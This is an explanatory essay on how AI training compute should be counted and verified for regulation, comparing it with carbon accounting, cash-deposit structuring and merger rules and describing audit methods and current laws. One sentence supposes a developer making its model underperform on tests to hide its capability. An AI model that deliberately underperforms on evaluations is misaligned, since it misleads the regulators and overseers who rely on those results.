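A company that reports its greenhouse gas emissions has to decide how much of its suppliers' pollution to include, much as an AI developer has to decide what to do about teacher models and purchased data. Most large companies use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It divides emissions into three scopes:

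- **Scope 1** covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries.
- **Scope 2** covers the production of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys.
- **Scope 3** covers everything else in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products.

For an AI developer, the final training run resembles scope 1 emissions, and the compute another company used to train a teacher model resembles scope 3 emissions.

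Before it sorts its emissions into scopes, a company has to choose an organisational boundary. It can count its ownership share of each operation, or it can count all the emissions from operations it controls and none from the rest. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year. Company P owns 60 per cent of it, while company Q owns 40 per cent and runs it. They could report the following scope 1 emissions, in tonnes:

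| P's method | Q's method | P reports | Q reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership share | Ownership share | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | Operational control | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | Ownership share | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Ownership share | Operational control | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |

In the third row, 60,000 tonnes are missing from scope 1 although both companies have followed the standard. P should include its share under scope 3, but many companies report only part of that scope. If two AI companies trained a model together and the law let each choose its own boundary, some of the compute could go uncounted in the same way.

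Outsourcing can also make emissions seem to fall. A company that sells its lorries and hires a haulier moves the emissions from scope 1 to scope 3, even if the same lorries drive the same routes. If it leaves the haulier out of its report and the change is significant, the Protocol requires it to recalculate the figures for its starting year, so that readers don't mistake the move for a cut in emissions.

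Scope 3 counts many emissions more than once. The emissions from a delivery van's fuel belong in the delivery company's scope 1, and in scope 3 for both the oil company and the van's manufacturer. The Protocol accepts this because each company can help reduce those emissions. Double counting is a problem only when someone adds up different companies' scope 3 totals and treats the sum as the world's emissions.

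Poor supplier data is a bigger problem. A company that can't get figures from its suppliers often estimates their emissions by multiplying what it spent by an industry average. At an illustrative 1.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar, $10 million of steel comes to 15,000 tonnes. If the company negotiates the price down to $8 million, its reported emissions fall to 12,000 tonnes for the same steel. If the steelmaker halves its emissions instead, the reported figure doesn't change. Casper and colleagues' method of estimating a teacher model's compute from the price of its outputs has the same weakness, since a developer that got a discount would report less compute.

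California's 2023 climate disclosure law requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report scope 3 emissions, but they face no penalty for mistakes if they had a reasonable basis for the figures and disclosed them in good faith. This is fair to a company whose supplier won't cooperate, but it also protects one that doesn't try very hard to get better data.

The Protocol is stricter about small omissions and rejects automatic exemptions for sources below a certain size, because allowing them amounts to agreeing on an underestimate in advance. The same criticism applies to the 20 per cent allowance that Erben and colleagues proposed for compute.

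Carbon accounting suggests that developers should report their own training, purchased computing and upstream models on separate lines, and say which companies each line covers. A regulator could then decide which lines count towards a threshold, and a developer couldn't hide work by moving it from one line to another. But carbon accounting offers little help with choosing the threshold. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whichever company emits it, whereas the compute used for a teacher model benefits some student models far more than others.

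### Splitting cash deposits

Some laws deal with gaming by making the purpose of an arrangement matter. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to find money laundering and tax evasion. Banks must add up deposits they know belong to the same person, but only within one business day, so a customer with $27,000 could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. In 1986, Congress therefore made it a crime, known as structuring, to split up transactions to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally.

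Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and went to several banks, buying a cheque for less than $10,000 at each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors now have to show that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid a report. They can use the pattern of deposits as evidence, along with anything the person told a bank clerk.

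Honest people can produce the same pattern. A shop owner whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises may deposit the cash before it reaches that amount. Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, kept her deposits small because her mother had told her that larger ones meant paperwork for the bank. In 2013 the tax authorities seized about $33,000 from her account without charging her with a crime, and returned it only after she fought the case. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed 278 structuring investigations and found that the money came from a legal source in 91 per cent of them.

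The government could do this because it needed much weaker evidence to seize money than to convict someone. In 2019, Congress barred the tax authorities from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the person was hiding another crime.

A purpose test therefore needs more evidence than a suspicious pattern, and the penalty should fit the harm. If a regulator found several training runs just below a threshold, it could ask for an explanation before accusing anyone. AI developers are in a better position than Hinders was because they have lawyers, keep records of why they made technical decisions, and can ask the regulator about a plan in advance. So a compute rule with a purpose test would put far fewer innocent people at risk.

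### Mergers in several pieces

Companies planning a large merger in the United States have to notify the government and normally wait 30 days before completing it. This duty depends partly on the size of the deal, so companies could try to avoid it by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. Under section 801.90 of the merger-notification rules, regulators disregard any transaction or other device that companies use to avoid the duty, and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

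The rule comes with an example about a chain of 20 hardware stores and a threshold of $50 million. The buyer signs five contracts for $12 million each and takes over four stores a day for five days. No single contract reaches the threshold, but the buyer ends up with the whole chain for $60 million. If the companies used five contracts to avoid notification, regulators treat the contracts as one.

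To prove that an arrangement was meant to avoid notification, regulators can use its timing, the companies' internal documents and the lack of any other business reason for it. In 1996, Sara Lee, a consumer goods company, paid $3.1 million to settle charges that it had split a purchase of shoe-polish businesses to avoid notification. Penalties have since grown and in 2025 could exceed $53,000 for each day of a violation.

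For honest companies, the rule's main burdens are legal advice and uncertainty. A buyer may have a good reason to purchase a business in stages, for example because it can't yet raise all the money. It can ask the Federal Trade Commission's staff for an informal opinion before it goes ahead. If they think it has to notify, it usually loses a few weeks. That is much less serious than losing a bank account, partly because regulators start by requiring the notification a company tried to avoid.

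Under a similar rule, a regulator could treat the three companies that trained one model in stages, using 7, 2 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, as a single project of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if they had divided the work to stay below the European threshold. The rule wouldn't apply if the companies were unconnected and each had built on the previous one's model for commercial reasons, however capable the finished model was.

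Intent to avoid the threshold would also be harder to prove in AI training than in a merger. A company rarely has a good commercial reason to buy 20 hardware stores under five contracts on five consecutive days, but a developer that trains a small model on a large one's outputs can almost always say truthfully that small models are cheaper to run.

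## Designing and checking a count that is hard to game

A developer can lower its compute total by moving work into an activity that the rule leaves out. A standard can make this harder by counting all the compute behind a model unless a published list exempts it. The list might contain recomputation, tests, and general experiments that pass no parameters or data to the final model. The developer would then have to count any new training method from the start, whereas under a rule that lists what to include, the method would stay out of the total until the regulator noticed it.

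Each exemption makes measurement harder. Erben and colleagues point out that chip records can't separate two processes running on the same chip. A developer that wanted to exempt one of them might have to move it to separate hardware and accept slower communication. They therefore advise against excluding specific techniques. That advice is hard to reconcile with their exclusion of most synthetic data.

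The total should also carry over when a model passes from one company to another. Affiliates and formal partners would report as one developer, and anyone who passed on a private model's parameters would have to state the compute used to produce them. In the invented chain of three companies, A would declare 7 × 10^24 FLOP to B, and B would declare 9 × 10^24 to C. C would then know that its own work brought the total to 11 × 10^24. This requirement would burden buyers, who can't check a seller's figure. A regulator could let them rely on a signed statement and hold the seller liable if it was false.

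### Separate triggers for cost and compute

A compute count misses anything a developer pays people to make. Suppose two developers each use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and spend another $30 million on training data. One pays scientists to write the data, which adds nothing to its compute. The other generates the data on chips rented at $2 an hour, so its $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A third developer does the same work as the second on its own chips, at a cost of 78 cents per chip-hour.

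With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and another, invented for this example, of $40 million, the law would treat them as follows:

| Developer | Compute | Cost | Regulated if both are required? | Regulated if either is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays scientists for data | 0.8 × 10^25 | $41 million | No | Yes |
| Generates data on rented chips | 2.9 × 10^25 | $41 million | Yes | Yes |
| Generates data on its own chips | 2.9 × 10^25 | $16 million | No | Yes |

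Two of the three developers escape when a law covers only models that exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. None escapes when exceeding either threshold is enough. Switching from machine-made to human-made data also helps a developer less under this rule, because it lowers the compute total but often raises the cost total. Casper and colleagues likewise favour letting each threshold trigger coverage independently.

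Erben and colleagues see little benefit in cost thresholds. They estimate that computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so after five years the same money buys about 4.5 times as many operations. There is also no standard for whether a cost total should include salaries and experiments. These are good reasons not to rely on cost alone, but a developer that spends its money on scientists instead of compute would escape any rule based only on compute.

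A cost trigger needs its own definition, including a published price for chip time. It would also apply to some companies that spend heavily on data for a weak model. Those companies would need a way to show that the model poses little risk, which developers above the European compute threshold already have.

### One line of an itemised report

A single total hides the choices behind it. An itemised report would give each activity its own line, including the activities that the developer thinks are exempt. For the synthetic data in the invented ledger, the line might contain:

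| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Rewriting web pages as textbook passages for pre-training |
| Company and hardware | A subsidiary of the developer, on rented H100s |
| Model used | The developer's own, with 100 billion active parameters; trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours and utilisation | 1.05 million hours at a measured 40 per cent |
| Compute | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Second estimate | 2 × 100 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
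| Cost at the published price | $2.1 million |
| Output | One token in ten kept; not published |
| Counted towards the threshold? | Yes |
| Evidence | Cloud invoices and job records |

The regulator could add up the same lines under a narrow definition or a wide one. It would also see the teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the law didn't count it toward the student's total. If lawmakers later changed the definition, developers wouldn't need to collect new records.

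Developers already have much of this information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies have built systems to log and label the compute each project uses. These systems don't share a standard, so categories may differ between companies, or even between divisions of the same company. CSET compares this with financial accounts, where common principles let investors compare businesses.

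Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time, rather than a record of every chip, because hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes. Developers would send a short notice when they allocate the chips, typically three to four weeks before training, then a fuller report after training and another once the model is final.

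### Avoidance, designation and revision

Some developers could fill in every line honestly and still arrange their work to avoid the threshold. An anti-avoidance clause like the one in American merger law would make them count the compute as if the arrangement didn't exist. The regulator could limit the uncertainty for honest companies by offering rulings in advance and fining only developers that hid something.

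The clause would do little about distillation, where a motive is hard to prove. A power to designate models works better there because the regulator doesn't have to prove a motive. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, data, benchmark results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months.

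Erben and colleagues rely on this power to answer the objection that small models can be dangerous too. The Commission can designate the few that are dangerous without lowering the threshold for everyone. But its staff have to notice the model first, and a developer can't be sure in advance what they will decide. The American state laws grant no such power, so a gap in a definition does more damage there.

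The threshold also needs regular revision. According to Erben and colleagues, more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while society's growing ability to cope with AI and the regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it. In 2025 they recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they expected the lower figure to cover too many older models. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 ranged from 25 to about 2,000 for dates up to August 2026, so any fixed threshold risked covering too many models or too few.

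The threshold could be set automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run, but developers could game this too. If the largest known run is 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26. A company that announces a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26, which exempts any of its models trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues warn about this kind of strategic disclosure and prefer continuous assessment by an expert body, along with formal reviews twice a year.

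California reviews its definitions once a year, but the review can only produce recommendations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that more models may cross the compute threshold as technology advances, which could bring in companies the law was not meant to cover. A stronger version would let a regulator change the threshold within limits set by the legislature, and require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it rejected a recommendation.

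### Comparing estimates

A good definition helps only if somebody can check the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no computing the auditor can't see. Lifland was writing about how companies divide their chips between research and other uses, but both checks also apply to a model's training total.

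The easiest check is to compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That test is very loose, because they expect honest estimates to differ by at most a factor of two. A developer with estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 would pass it. A regulator could ask for an explanation whenever the gap exceeded a factor of two, and treat it as evidence of a breach only if the developer could not explain it satisfactorily.

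Electricity use offers a third estimate. Suppose each H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. A developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the training cluster used 14 gigawatt-hours:

14 million kWh ÷ 1.4 kW = 10 million chip-hours ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer would have to give an answer, though it might have a good one, such as customers using the same cluster. The AI Act already requires developers to document energy use and training time as well as compute.

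A developer that supplies all three sets of inputs can make them agree, so Erben and colleagues accept that comparing them won't catch a careful fraud. Researchers are working on direct measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the electric current supplied to a chip matches the work its operator declared. The check needs a reference for comparison, so the study also tests it with incomplete or corrupt references.

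In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the developer seals a record of each training step and regularly saves a copy of the model. An auditor then picks some steps, reruns them and compares the results with the record. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, planting two false reports and one skipped update, and the audit rejected the run. The audit took about 145 seconds, or 40 per cent as long as the training.

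Replay could expose extra training hidden between two saved copies, because the declared steps wouldn't lead from one copy to the other. It couldn't reveal a discarded branch or an undeclared teacher model. If the ratio stayed at 40 per cent, auditing a 10^25 FLOP run would cost more than $5 million in chip time, although an auditor could sample a smaller share of a long run.

### Records held by other companies

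Cloud companies hold better evidence than the developer's own paperwork, because they keep usage records to bill their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit that would use these records to enforce American export rules. The cloud company would calculate each customer's total with the hardware-based formula. Twice a year, it would send the total and supporting bills to an accredited auditor or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs export controls.

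A customer could avoid detection by splitting its work among cloud companies. If it used 4 × 10^24 FLOP at one, 4 × 10^24 at another and 3 × 10^24 at a third, none would see a total above the European threshold. The export proposal therefore calls for cloud companies to share information. They would also have to identify the people behind each customer, as banks do to prevent money laundering, so that subsidiaries of one company didn't look like unrelated businesses.

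Cloud records give an upper limit on training compute, because they show how much computing a customer used but not always whether it went to training a model or serving users. Erben and colleagues suggest looking at the type of work as well as the amount, since tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks on a fast network probably indicate a large training run. Getting the records is a harder problem for the European Commission, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe and the AI Act doesn't clearly entitle the Commission to cloud companies' data. Developers could volunteer the records as proof, but those with something to hide would be least likely to.

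This check is also weaker when the developer and the cloud company are the same business. A regulator could keep a list of large clusters, based on company announcements and chip sales. Meta, for example, announced plans for 350,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours. The regulator could therefore use the list to identify which companies could train a model above the threshold, but not which models they trained.

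### Suspicious performance and whistleblowers

A model that performs far better than its declared compute would predict deserves a closer look. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its model matches one that took 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a typical developer would now need about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the earlier model, or about 2.8 times the declared figure.

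The gap might come from a false report, a better method, a teacher model whose compute was not counted, or training on the test questions. Regulators could therefore use the result as a reason to ask questions, but not to impose a fine. This is still one of the few checks that can cover models reported below the threshold without access to private records, and it could help regulators find where a legal definition leaves out too much. A developer could defeat it by making the model underperform on tests, but would then have trouble advertising how good the model was.

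Employees can report what outsiders can't measure. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues want secure channels for staff at cloud companies as well as AI developers. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). But its special protections cover staff who work on critical safety risks, so an engineer who maintains the training cluster may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

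Few employees know a model's total training cost or compute. An engineer may know that the company discarded three training branches but not whether the legal team counted them. Itemised reports would help if companies showed the relevant lines to the people who did the work, who could then recognise false or missing entries.

### Dean and Larsen's audit proposal

An outside auditor can combine these checks and see documents that a company wouldn't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies. Dean and Larsen propose a more specific audit of computing that would show the public what share of a company's chips goes into making AI more capable, so that a promise to slow down would be believable.

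Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Log the work.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, and a link to any AI agent that started them. Jobs that run a model for customers need the model's name, the number of tokens, and a note of whether the output later feeds into training.
2. **Classify it.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, then uses AI models and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. It also estimates how much computing sat idle, such as spare chips and new racks that haven't started work.
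3. **Publish the result.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company discloses the division of its computing, the method, the estimated error and any discrepancy that the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. **Verify it.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for capabilities research, 19 per cent for customers, 4 per cent for filters against misuse and 4 per cent for other research, while 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training data, so Dean and Larsen add it to the capabilities share, making 66 per cent. This would stop a company from hiding the production of training data among its customer services.

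They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors.

Dean and Larsen say the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on research would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even with that incentive. This figure is a forecast for a proposed system. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

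Even an error of 6 per cent could matter a great deal. One limit that has been discussed would cap capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computing. If the error is also a share of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, which is two-fifths more than the limit.

The same error would be too large for checking individual models. A company with 100,000 H100s running all year at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Six per cent of that is about 7.5 × 10^25, enough to train seven models at the European threshold. The detailed log would be more useful than the published percentages for checking a single model, because an auditor could start with the finished model, trace it back through the jobs and datasets that went into it, and add up the compute.

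### What the laws require so far

Current laws rely mainly on documents and penalties:

| Law or bill | Main way to check a developer | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand technical documents, including compute and energy figures | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Whistleblower protections and civil penalties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers file a disclosure statement with the state | January 2027 |
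| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers need a yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 27 (bill) | Independent verification of how developers divide their computing | October 2028 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes. These assessments don't have to include the compute total. The independent audits that lawmakers dropped from the bill would have begun in 2030, according to the California State Assembly.

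Illinois will therefore be the first state with compulsory audits. But the law applies only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations, so one that wrongly reports 9 × 10^25 may never be audited. To catch undercounting, audits have to check the total itself and include some developers below the threshold. A regulator could choose these at random from those that reported more than half the threshold, and add any whose models seemed too capable for the compute they reported.

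States can also phase in verification. In 2018, California's air regulator added third-party verification requirements to its existing Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which aims to reduce the carbon intensity of transport fuel, according to CARB's *LCFS Verification*. A similar sequence for AI would give companies time to build their records and auditors time to learn the work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

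### Objections

Small companies could struggle with detailed reports. In 2025, California lawmakers added a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California State Assembly. A compute standard could go further by letting small developers use a cloud bill to prove that they are below the compute threshold. Two million H100 hours give only about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even in the fast 8-bit format and at 60 per cent utilisation. A company that rented no more than that, and didn't build on anyone else's private model, could skip the itemised report.

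CSET suggests free accounting tools that work with any cloud provider, so that start-ups don't have to design their own. These would most help companies just above the exemption, which use enough computing to need proper records but may have nobody to keep them.

Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets. The parameter-based method requires a model's size and the amount of training data, which a rival could use to work out how the developer trained the model. Erben and colleagues consider hardware figures less sensitive, which is one reason they prefer the hardware-based method. The regulator could keep the itemised report confidential and publish only a rounded total.

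Some developers wouldn't trust a regulator or auditor with the details either. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on the developer's network that send information to a closed environment. Equipment there would check the developer's work and release only a report in a format both sides had agreed on beforehand. Neither side would have to take the other's word that any digital component was trustworthy, because the design relies on repeating calculations and physically monitoring the equipment. The design is still provisional, so a confidential report to a regulator or auditor is more practical for now.

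Frequent revisions could disrupt developers' planning, since a large training run takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a likely range for future thresholds. A regulator could also apply the rules in force when a run started, but developers might then start runs in name only to lock in a favourable rule. The regulator could prevent this by letting the old rule expire after six months and applying the new one to any later training.

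The hardest objection comes from Erben and colleagues themselves, who warn that every definition creates incentives for designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". When the regulator closes one gap, developers have a reason to look for another, so the regulator may spend years revising the definition.

No standard can remove that incentive completely. Counting new methods by default makes a gap harder to find, and regulators could see from itemised reports when work starts moving into an exempt category. A designation power lets them act on a particular model before they have fixed the definition. But they will usually learn about a new design only after a company has trained a model with it, and by then the company may already have released the model.
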